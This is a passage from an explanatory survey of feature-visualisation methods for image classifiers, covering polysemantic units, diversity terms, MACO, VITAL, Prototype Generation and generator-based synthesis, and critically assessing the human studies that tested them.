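Inner units are harder to interpret because nobody knows in advance whether their facets belong together. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune found no noticeable facets in the first two layers, but increasing variety from the third layer on. The image synthesised for one unit in the sixth layer looked like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver. The 15 photographs that activated the unit most strongly contained turtles and divers, but also whales and sharks, so it may respond to "something underwater". Someone who saw only the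 synthesised image might have guessed that the unit responded to divers with turtles, or to two unrelated things.

The researchers couldn't tell whether the unit really combines several kinds of object or whether their clustering had mixed them up. They tried two other methods for tracing its response back to parts of the image, but neither answered the question. Their hidden-layer examples were also hand-picked to show variety, so they don't show how common such blends are.

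The second meaning of a polysemantic unit is easy to miss. Suppose, hypothetically, that the best image of a dog's face excites such a unit to a level of 10 and the best image of a car wheel to 8. An optimiser that maximises only activation would favour the face. If a diversity term adds 3 points for a different-looking image, the wheel scores higher than the face, because $8 + 3 > 10$. If it adds 6 points, an unrelated image that excites the unit to only 5 also scores higher than the face, because $5 + 6 > 10$. A researcher who doesn't know about the wheel can't tell that 3 is a good setting and 6 is not. *Feature Visualization*, by Olah and colleagues, warns that even a genuine example can mislead people by showing only one facet of what a unit represents.

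### Very different images near the peak

Facets also exist in early layers, but they are easier to overlook there. In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018), Cadena, Weis and colleagues use two types of cell that Hubel and Wiesel found in the visual cortex to illustrate the problem. Both types respond to stripes of a certain width and orientation. A simple cell responds only if the light and dark stripes are in the right places, while a complex cell responds wherever they fall.

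Real complex cells are unlikely to be perfectly indifferent to position. Let $\varphi$ be the phase of the stripes, meaning how far they have shifted sideways, and suppose that a cell responds as

$$r(\varphi) = \cos^2\varphi + 0.8\sin^2\varphi.$$

The complex cell's response never falls below 80% of its maximum, whatever the phase. But the optimiser will still climb to $\varphi = 0°$ or $180°$, where the response is exactly 1. The picture will show stripes in one fixed position or its exact reverse, much like the picture of a simple cell. It won't show that the cell responds strongly at every phase, which is what makes it complex.

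To find such properties, Cadena and colleagues optimised a whole set of images together. They maximised

$$\sum_i a(x_i) + \alpha\sum_i \log P(x_i) + \lambda \min_{i \ne j} d(x_i, x_j),$$

where $P(x)$ is the probability of an image under a model of natural photographs and $d$ measures how differently two images activate the previous layer. They raised $\lambda$ as far as they could while keeping the average activation above 90% of the maximum.

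In one early layer of the classifier VGG-19, adding the diversity term made the two most similar images in a set at least twice as different, and up to a hundred times as different for some units. One unit responded to a dark grid on a lighter background of any colour, whatever the position or angle of its lines. Another responded to a circular shape in the lower half of its field of view, in various sizes and colours. Units in an untrained network of the same design tolerated much less variation, so VGG-19 must have learned this tolerance. A person who saw only one image for the first unit would probably think that the grid's position and angle mattered.

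The formula rewards a larger minimum distance between any two images, rather than a larger average distance, because the optimiser could raise the average by putting half the images at one phase and half at the opposite phase, with none in between. Olah and colleagues' diversity term adds up similarities over all pairs, so it might have the same weakness.

Cadena and colleagues also studied single neurons instead of channels. Averaging over positions makes every channel look tolerant of shifts, whether or not its individual neurons are.

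A picture of a feature's strongest possible response may also show the feature at a stage of processing where it is less often active. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) makes pictures of features inside diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise over many steps. It compares how often a feature is among the most active at each step with how strongly an optimiser can excite it there. For one feature, the optimiser got the strongest response at a step where the feature was less often active.

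### Features that are not in one unit

So far the picture has shown too little of what one unit does. People can also go wrong by assuming that the unit is the right thing to look at. Suppose unit A adds up evidence for dogs and evidence for cars, and unit B responds only to dogs. The next layer can recover the evidence for cars by subtracting:

$$(\text{dog} + \text{car}) - \text{dog} = \text{car}.$$

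Suppose a layer has two units that both respond most strongly to dogs, and one of them responds almost as strongly to cars. The synthesised images of both units may show only dogs, so someone who looked at them might conclude that the network can't detect cars at that layer. GoogLeNet similarly spreads its car signal over units that mainly detect dogs.

In a 2015 passage that Geirhos and colleagues quote, the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte suspected that units with an obvious meaning might be exceptions, and that essential information might be in weak activity across many units. Synthesising an image for a combination of units can reveal such information only if the researcher already knows which combination to use.

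A picture can also mislead when it shows features that excite other units as much as the one it was made for. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues gives the example of a picture made for the "hartebeest" class unit, which is likely to excite the "impala" unit strongly too because the two African antelopes look alike. The picture may not show what distinguishes a hartebeest.

One remedy is to maximise the unit's share of the activity in its layer,

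$$s_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}.$$

If the "hartebeest" score is 12, the "impala" score is 11 and all others are negligible, the softmax probability of "hartebeest" is about 73%. Increasing the gap from 1 to 3 raises it to about 95%. The optimiser can widen the gap by drawing a better hartebeest or by removing whatever looks like an impala. Olah and colleagues preferred to maximise the raw score because of the second possibility. Since the two objectives measure different things, a reader needs to know which one produced a picture before deciding what it shows.

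### Details that people do not notice

A unit's activation could come partly from a faint pattern that covers the whole image, even though a viewer who sees a dog's head in the picture will usually credit the head. The 2019 survey mentions an adversarial example of this kind, in which a network labels a barely altered photograph of a school bus "ostrich", an answer that the visible bus doesn't explain.

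A small calculation shows how a faint pattern can compete with an obvious shape. Suppose a unit adds up all $d$ pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of size $w$ that may be positive or negative. A shape that covers 4% of the image and changes its pixels by half the full brightness range can raise the activation by at most

$$0.04\,d \times 0.5 \times w = 0.02\,dw.$$

Changing every pixel by only 2% of the range, each in the direction that increases the unit's activation, raises that activation by $d \times 0.02 \times w$, which is the same amount. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, that is about five brightness levels per pixel. Real units are more complicated, but this calculation shows why the most visible part of a picture needn't be the most important part.

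Random shifts and smoothness penalties discourage fine-grained patterns, but a finished picture may still contain them. If the picture seems to show a dog's head, a more direct test would be to erase the head and measure how far the neuron's activation falls, then restore the head and blur the finest detail instead. If blurring reduced the activation more than erasing the head did, the head would be a poor explanation of what the neuron responds to.

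A synthesised image can mislead researchers if it contains fine patterns they can't see, but removing all of these patterns can mislead them too. The research project Explainable Intelligent Systems argues in an essay that nobody has conclusively shown that these patterns are absent from photographs or useless to a classifier. If a network does use them, a smooth, readable picture leaves out part of what the network has learned.

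### Adjusting the method until the pictures look right

An optimiser adjusts a synthesised image to excite a unit, and researchers adjust the method until the images look good to them. The essay from Explainable Intelligent Systems describes the researchers' adjustments as a search for pictures that people can understand. Researchers have usually dropped the settings that gave unreadable pictures, so a collection of readable ones is weak evidence that the network's units are easy to understand.

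The essay compares this with a familiar problem in psychology. If a scientist tries many ways of analysing the same data and reports the one that gives a striking result, the result may be due to chance. Suppose that a setting has a 5% chance of producing a picture that looks meaningful but misrepresents the unit. After 20 independent tries, the chance of getting at least one such picture is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

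This is only an illustration, because settings are rarely independent and nobody has measured the 5%. But it shows why a convincing picture is weaker evidence if it took a long search to find.

Researchers often choose settings for synthesised images by eye, even in careful work. Cadena and colleagues chose both the strength of their photographic prior and the 90% limit on activation by visual inspection. For one figure, Geirhos and colleagues stopped the optimiser when the pictures looked best, which was after anywhere from 6 to 512 steps. They explain that there is no principled way to choose. A person's idea of what a unit should look like has therefore already influenced the pictures, though this doesn't make them wrong.

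The choice of method sometimes affects general conclusions about networks. Early synthesised images were often unrecognisable, although networks labelled them with confidence, and some researchers concluded that networks learn only a few local features of each class. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues produced images of more complete objects and took them as evidence that networks also learn the overall structure of a class. But one of their techniques started from averages of photographs, and the other updated the centre of the image more than the edges to favour a single central object. Their conclusion may well be right, but the pictures alone can't establish it, because the researchers had designed the techniques to produce the kind of structure they then found.

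Researchers can reduce this problem by fixing their settings on one group of units and then judging pictures of another group that they haven't seen. Zimmermann and colleagues partly did this in 2023, when they chose the strength of the diversity term by a rule about activation rather than by appearance. The essay accepts exploratory work with pictures as a necessary first step, as long as nobody presents the results as a test of a hypothesis. Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend using synthesised images to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it. They show that someone who controls a model can alter it so that its visualisations no longer match its behaviour, so outside inspectors can't rely on the pictures.

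## Do newer synthesis methods give people a better understanding?

Most of the human experiments used Fourier pictures, with settings from 2017. Newer methods produce pictures with less noise and fewer repeated fragments, but people don't necessarily learn more about the network from a clearer picture. Most of the evidence comes from researchers testing their own methods.

### MACO: fixing the strength of every wave

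Fel and colleagues developed magnitude-constrained optimisation, or MACO, because the ordinary Fourier method gave unreadable pictures on recent networks. The Fourier method slows the growth of high frequencies but sets no limit on how strong they can become. MACO separates each Fourier coefficient into a strength $r$ and a phase $\varphi$:

$$X[u,v] = r[u,v]\,e^{i\varphi[u,v]}.$$

The program calculates the average strength of each wave over a large set of photographs, such as ImageNet, and keeps $r$ at these values throughout. The optimiser adjusts only the phases:

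$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Bigl[a\bigl(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\bigr)\Bigr].$$

It can therefore slide each set of stripes sideways but can't make the stripes stronger or fainter. This still leaves a lot of freedom, because an edge appears wherever many sets of stripes line up. Fel and colleagues cite research which found that people rely more on phase than on strength to recognise objects.

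The gradient shows why noise can't build up. At pixel $p$, wave $k$ contributes $r_k\cos(\theta_k(p)+\varphi_k)$, where $\theta_k(p)$ grows steadily across the image. If $g(p)$ is the gradient of the activation at that pixel, then

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial \varphi_k} = -\,r_k\sum_p g(p)\,\sin\bigl(\theta_k(p)+\varphi_k\bigr).$$

In MACO, a persistent high-frequency gradient shifts the phase of a wave until its stripes are in the best position, where the derivative with respect to phase is zero. In the ordinary Fourier method, the same gradient would keep strengthening the wave at every step. MACO therefore needs only 256 steps and two random transformations, added noise and random crops, whereas Fel and colleagues used ten transformations for the Fourier pictures.

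A drawback of MACO is that it can't produce every image. If a unit responds best to stripes of a single width, its ideal picture contains one strong wave and little else, but MACO has to include all the other waves at their usual strength in natural images. A viewer may mistake these extra waves for something the unit detects. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a picture may have to depart from the frequencies of natural images to reveal a false cue that a network relies on. They also provide a transparency mask, which averages the pixel gradients over the whole run and fades the areas where the gradients were small.

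MACO did better than the Fourier method on the MACO paper's automatic measures, which used 500 class pictures for each of three networks. Six other classifiers gave the intended label to 82% to 97% of the MACO pictures made for a ResNet, compared with 20% to 64% of the Fourier ones. For a vision transformer, the ranges were 48% to 84% for MACO and 25% to 62% for Fourier. MACO's advantage was small on FID, a standard measure of how far a set of images differs from a set of photographs. It scored 242 against 258 for the vision transformer, and 313 against 318 for the ResNet.

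A network can also respond more strongly to pictures that look less plausible. Fel and colleagues tested MACO on FlexiViT, another vision transformer, and removed the mask, the crops and the added noise one after another. The average class score rose from 5.1 to 11.7, while the pictures became less like photographs on both of their measures.

### What people learned from MACO pictures

In September 2023, Fel and colleagues recruited 191 people online for a version of the occlusion task, in which people choose between two partly covered copies of a photograph. The 57 trials covered 19 class units, such as "peacock", "broccoli" and "obelisk", in each of three networks: VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. One group saw four Fourier pictures for each unit, two groups saw MACO pictures, one with the mask and one without, and a control group saw no pictures.

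The researchers had first placed the squares as Zimmermann and colleagues did in 2021. The square meant to keep the activation high often landed on the background, and in a pilot with 42 people, even the control group chose correctly 83% of the time. For the main experiment, the researchers moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object.

The analysis compares the odds of a correct answer, $p/(1-p)$, on a logarithmic scale. MACO pictures without the mask raised the log-odds by 0.92 compared with no pictures and by 0.66 compared with Fourier pictures, which multiplies the odds by about 2.5 and 1.9 respectively. For example, if people without pictures chose correctly 60% of the time, these figures would correspond to about 79% with MACO pictures and 66% with Fourier pictures.

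MACO pictures, with or without the mask, had a statistically significant advantage over both Fourier pictures and no pictures. The difference between Fourier pictures and no pictures was not statistically significant, although the published comparisons imply a gain of about 0.26. That gain is roughly twice the standard error of the other comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show that Fourier pictures are useless. The mask didn't measurably help, and people who saw it did slightly worse than people who saw MACO pictures without it.

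Fel and colleagues' experiment shows that MACO has an average benefit over the three networks, but not that its lead grows with depth. They compared a statistical model in which the type of picture had the same effect for all three networks with one in which the effect could differ, and chose the simpler one because the two fitted about equally well. Their conclusion that MACO helps people understand deeper models where the Fourier method fails therefore goes further than their analysis supports. People also found the vision transformer harder to predict than either of the other networks.

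The choice of class units limits what we can conclude about understanding. When one square covers the peacock and the other covers a different object, someone who recognises a peacock in the MACO pictures can choose the photograph that leaves it visible without knowing anything else about the network. When both squares cover parts of the peacock, the pictures could convey more, such as whether the head or the tail matters. A control group that read only the word "peacock" would have shown how much the pictures add to the name of the class. No group saw natural exemplars either, so we can't tell from this experiment whether MACO closes the gap that Borowski and colleagues found between synthesised images and photographs.

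Fel and colleagues excluded 17 people who scored significantly below chance, which on 57 trials means about 21 or fewer correct answers. Some had probably misread the question, but a misleading picture could also make someone score below chance, and this rule would exclude those people too.

### VITAL: matching the activations of photographs

VITAL (Görgün and colleagues, 2025) optimises an image to produce the same range of activations inside the network as a set of photographs, rather than to maximise activation. For a class unit, the program picks 50 training photographs of the class at random. For an inner unit, it cuts the training photographs into patches and keeps the 50 that activate the unit most, with at most one from each photograph.

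The program then runs these reference images through the network and sorts each channel's activations from lowest to highest. It does the same for the synthesised image and compares the two sorted lists:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(z_{(i)} - \bar z'_{(i)}\bigr)^2,$$

where $z_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest activation among the channel's $n$ positions in the synthesised image, and $\bar z'_{(i)}$ is the average of the $i$-th smallest values in the reference images. The optimiser changes the pixels to reduce this difference over several layers, along with small penalties for noise.

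An invented example shows why this prevents repeated fragments. Suppose a channel detects eyes at four positions, and its sorted activations average 0, 0, 1 and 6 in the photographs, which typically contain one eye. A picture full of eyes might give 5, 5, 6 and 6. The loss is then $(25+25+25+0)/4 = 18.75$, and the optimiser can reduce it by removing eyes at three of the positions. The remaining eye can be anywhere because sorting discards the positions.

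Matching activations alone would also reproduce whatever often appears alongside the feature. If a unit detects birds' beaks, its reference patches may also contain grass, and the channels for grass will be active too. For inner units, VITAL multiplies each activation by a relevance score before matching. It gets the scores from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the unit's activation and divides it among the activations in earlier layers according to how much each contributed. A grass channel that contributes nothing to the beak unit gets a score near zero, so it barely affects the match.

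The main pictures of class units don't use relevance scores, but an experiment in the appendix tests their effect on the picture for "agaric", a type of mushroom. The picture made with the scores showed only the cap and the colour of the spores, while the one made without them showed the whole mushroom. Görgün and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between a picture that people can interpret and one that is faithful to the model's reasoning. If the relevance scores are right, the whole-mushroom picture is recognisable partly because it includes a stem that the network hardly uses.

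VITAL's pictures also depend heavily on the reference photographs, which removes much of the original case for synthesis. When the researchers added 20 images of other classes to the reference set, the share of pictures that CLIP labelled correctly fell from 67% to 47%. The ResNet-50 under study still labelled over 99% of them correctly, so its labels did not show that the pictures had become less representative.

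The program does help with polysemantic units. It can sort a unit's top patches into clusters and make a picture for each. For one ResNet-50 channel, it made pictures of a burrito and a dog's body, and for another, a mattress and a racing car. A person could also find these meanings by looking at the clusters of patches directly.

### VITAL's two user studies

The larger study had 58 volunteers and three parts. In the first, participants saw the name of a class and rated from 1 to 5 how well each method's picture reflected it. In the second, they saw photographic patches that strongly excited an inner unit and rated how well the VITAL and MACO pictures reflected those patches. VITAL received many more of the top ratings in both parts. But the ratings only record people's opinions of the pictures, so they can't show whether the pictures helped anyone predict anything. The design of the second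 part also favours VITAL, because VITAL's pictures are optimised to reproduce the activations of the same kind of patches.

In the third part, participants described a class picture in their own words without knowing the class. A language program then scored how close each description was to the class's true name. VITAL's median score was more than 0.2 higher than those of MACO and DeepInversion, an earlier method that maximises the class score while matching simpler statistics of the activations. This is good evidence that people recognise what VITAL's class pictures depict.

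The smaller study, with 42 participants, is closer to a test of understanding because it followed the occlusion experiments of Zimmermann and colleagues and of Fel and colleagues. It used four class units and nine inner units, all picked at random from a ResNet-50. If each participant judged one class unit and three inner units per method, the percentages correspond to whole numbers of answers, which the table includes.

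| Pictures shown | Class units correct | Inner units correct |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% (42 of 42) | 95% (120 of 126) |
| DeepInversion | 100% (42 of 42) | not available |
| MACO | 93% (39 of 42) | 89% (112 of 126) |
| Fourier | 90% (38 of 42) | 87% (110 of 126) |

Participants were also more confident with VITAL. On a scale up to 3, their confidence averaged 2.81 for class units and 2.43 for inner units, compared with 2.51 and 2.14 for MACO.

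VITAL may well be better than MACO, but this study doesn't establish it. The differences in accuracy amount to only a few answers. If the two methods were equally helpful for class units, all three mistakes would still fall on the same method in about a quarter of such experiments. For inner units, the gap is 6.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.4 if we treat the answers as independent. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the same people answered questions about the same nine units.

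The scores were so high that a better method had little room to show an advantage. In Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment, crowdworkers with Fourier pictures of GoogLeNet's inner units chose correctly only 67% of the time, so the 87% here suggests that these trials were much easier. Without a group that saw only the query photographs, we can't tell how well people would have done without the pictures. Such a baseline can be very high, as it was in Fel and colleagues' pilot (83%).

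Görgün and colleagues did not test photographs as an alternative to synthesised pictures. Their larger study used photographic patches only as the standard for judging the synthesised pictures. This matters more for VITAL than for the older methods, because anyone who makes a VITAL picture of an inner unit already has 50 patches that strongly excite the unit and could look at those instead. The study would need to show that the picture helps people more than the patches do, or that it adds something to the patches.

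Some of VITAL's pictures are unclear. The researchers list failures such as the pictures of an ambulance and a vacuum cleaner for the ResNet-50, and pictures from a vision transformer in which a scorpion and a water snake are hardly visible. Participants had little confidence in some of the pictures of inner units.

### Prototype Generation: weaker priors on purpose

MACO and VITAL add information about photographs to the method. Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, instead removed the Fourier parameterisation, so their program adjusts the pixels directly. It first optimises the image until the network assigns all classes about the same probability, so that the starting point doesn't favour any of them. It then raises the chosen class's score while applying random shifts, rotations and similar changes to the image, with a mild penalty for differences between neighbouring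 pixels. Tagade and Rumbelow tuned the random changes to keep the activations inside the network close to those of photographs.

Tagade and Rumbelow developed their method in response to Geirhos and colleagues' finding that a network processes synthesised images and photographs along different paths. For 11 classes, they averaged the activations of 100 photographs and measured the rank correlation between each image's activations and this average. Over the layers of a ResNet-18, the correlation averaged 0.54 for their synthesised images and 0.50 for individual photographs of the same class. For the "Alaskan malamute" unit, it was 0.53 with their method and 0.22 with Olah and colleagues' method.

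The improvement over the older images is large. The comparison with photographs is less impressive. Every photograph has accidental features, such as a particular background, that an average smooths out, so a synthesised image without them can be closer to the average than most photographs are. Geirhos and colleagues used a different test, comparing images with individual photographs. If two photographs share only what is typical of their class, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with the average, their correlation with each other is only about 0.25.

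Tagade and Rumbelow also respond to the theorems about what a peak can't reveal. They point out that ordinary testing gives no guarantee either, since two models can agree on every image in a test set and differ on the next one. This is a fair reply to anyone who would reject synthesised images for lacking a guarantee. But neither this argument nor natural activations show that people predict a network's behaviour better from these pictures.

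People judged the method's pictures in the SaTML 2024 competition, where it finished behind three other entries. For the competition, Tagade and Rumbelow had changed the 2023 version's objective and added a diversity term to bring out the trojans. In the competition report, written with Casper and colleagues, they accept that stronger priors might make features easier to recognise. They chose weak priors to avoid details that look sensible but may not reflect what the network has learned.

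### Searching inside an image generator

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a much stronger prior. They took a generator $G$ that other researchers had trained to turn the activations of a late layer of CaffeNet, a relative of AlexNet, back into realistic images. These activations are the code $y$ that the optimiser adjusts:

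$$y^* = \arg\max_y\; \bigl(a(G(y)) - \lambda\|y\|\bigr).$$

The program also keeps every number in the code within a range typical of photographs. The pictures looked far more realistic than earlier ones, partly because each number in the code affects the whole image. When the researchers used codes from earlier layers, in which each number describes only a small area, the pictures tended to contain repeated fragments.

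Image quality fell when the researchers used the generator built for CaffeNet to study GoogLeNet or a ResNet. They suggest that the generator suits networks with a similar design, or that gradients pass less well through deeper networks. Under either explanation, worse images for the ResNet's neurons don't mean that it has learned less.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that if a picture for the "lawn mower" unit contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit has learned to respond to grass. But the generator that made the picture learned from ImageNet photographs, in which lawn mowers usually stand on grass, so it might add grass even if the unit doesn't respond to it.

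They wrote that there was no rigorous way to measure how interpretable an image is to people, and they chose the settings that gave the best-looking images. They also found no correlation between how strongly an image excited a neuron and how recognisable it was. The prediction and occlusion experiments, four and five years later, showed that researchers can measure at least some kinds of understanding.

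Recent methods replace the 2016 generator with diffusion models. *DEXTER* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. The optimiser adjusts a soft prompt, a set of numbers used in place of fixed words. Stable Diffusion turns the resulting text into an image, the classifier processes the image, and the gradient passes back through the whole chain to the prompt. The program maximises the activation for inner units and the logarithm of the probability for class units.

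*ProDG* (2026) optimises prompts for another generator, FLUX, to make typical examples for a classifier without access to the classifier's training data. This could be useful for medical classifiers, whose training images are often confidential. But FLUX was itself trained on a large collection of other images. With either method, the generator may supply much of what a picture shows.

This problem is smaller when the diffusion model is the network under study. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* makes pictures of features that a sparse autoencoder found inside such a model. The optimiser adjusts the diffusion model's compressed image code, and the program adds the amount of noise that the model normally receives at each step. The optimiser can also start from an image that the model generated while the feature was artificially strengthened. If the model tends to generate whole objects, that tendency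 is part of what the researchers are studying.

### Better recognition or better understanding?

If an image generator with no connection to any classifier were asked for "a peacock", people would name the result correctly almost every time. The picture would therefore do very well in the third part of VITAL's larger study, and CLIP would also label it correctly. But it would contain no information about the network, so success at naming class pictures can't be evidence that people understand what the network has learned.

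A better test would use two networks that recognise the same class by different features. For example, one might respond mainly to a peacock's tail and the other to its blue neck. Participants would see pictures synthesised from one network, then predict how both networks respond when a square covers the tail or the neck. If the pictures convey something specific to that network, people should predict its responses better than the other's. If people predict both equally well, they have probably learned only that the class is "peacock".

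Readability still matters, because people can't learn from a picture that looks like noise. MACO's lead over the Fourier method in the occlusion task is the best evidence that a cleaner picture can help, and in 2023 people also did better with the cleaner pictures of the adversarially robust ResNet-50. But once a picture is readable, more realism may help little. In the SaTML competition, Casper and colleagues judged that FEUD, which redraws its pictures with a diffusion model, produced the most realistic ones, but RFLA-Gen2 set the record for helping people identify triggers.

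There is especially little human evidence on the inner features of vision transformers. Fel and colleagues tested only class units, and Görgün and colleagues took the units for their smaller study from a ResNet-50. In 2026, Colin and colleagues tested people on features of six vision transformers, but showed them synthesised images, photographs and heatmaps together. Zhu and Cangelosi compared a vision transformer with three convolutional networks by interpreting the pictures themselves.

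Researchers who compare their own method with others must also choose settings for the other methods, and published results suggest that these settings can make a large difference. In Fel and colleagues' paper, other classifiers correctly labelled at least 82% of the MACO pictures made for a ResNet. In Görgün and colleagues' paper, a ResNet-50 correctly labelled only 29% of the MACO pictures made for it. The two groups used different versions of the network and different image sizes, so both figures may be correct. But a network should usually give the right label to a picture optimised to raise its score for that class, so the 29% rate suggests that the settings suited this network poorly.

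The results for inner units raise the same doubt. Görgün and colleagues compared synthesised images of 90 units with the 50 photographs that excited each unit most. By their measure, Fourier pictures excited the unit more than a photograph did in only about 31% of comparisons, and MACO pictures in only 26%. By contrast, Borowski and colleagues' Fourier pictures had excited GoogLeNet's units about ten times as strongly as the best photographs. The weak pictures in the VITAL comparison may therefore be due to an optimiser that worked badly on this ResNet-50, as well as to the limits of the older methods.

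The SaTML competition avoided part of this problem because each team prepared its own pictures and the organisers tested them on people. A similar contest for inner units could include the top photographs as an entry.
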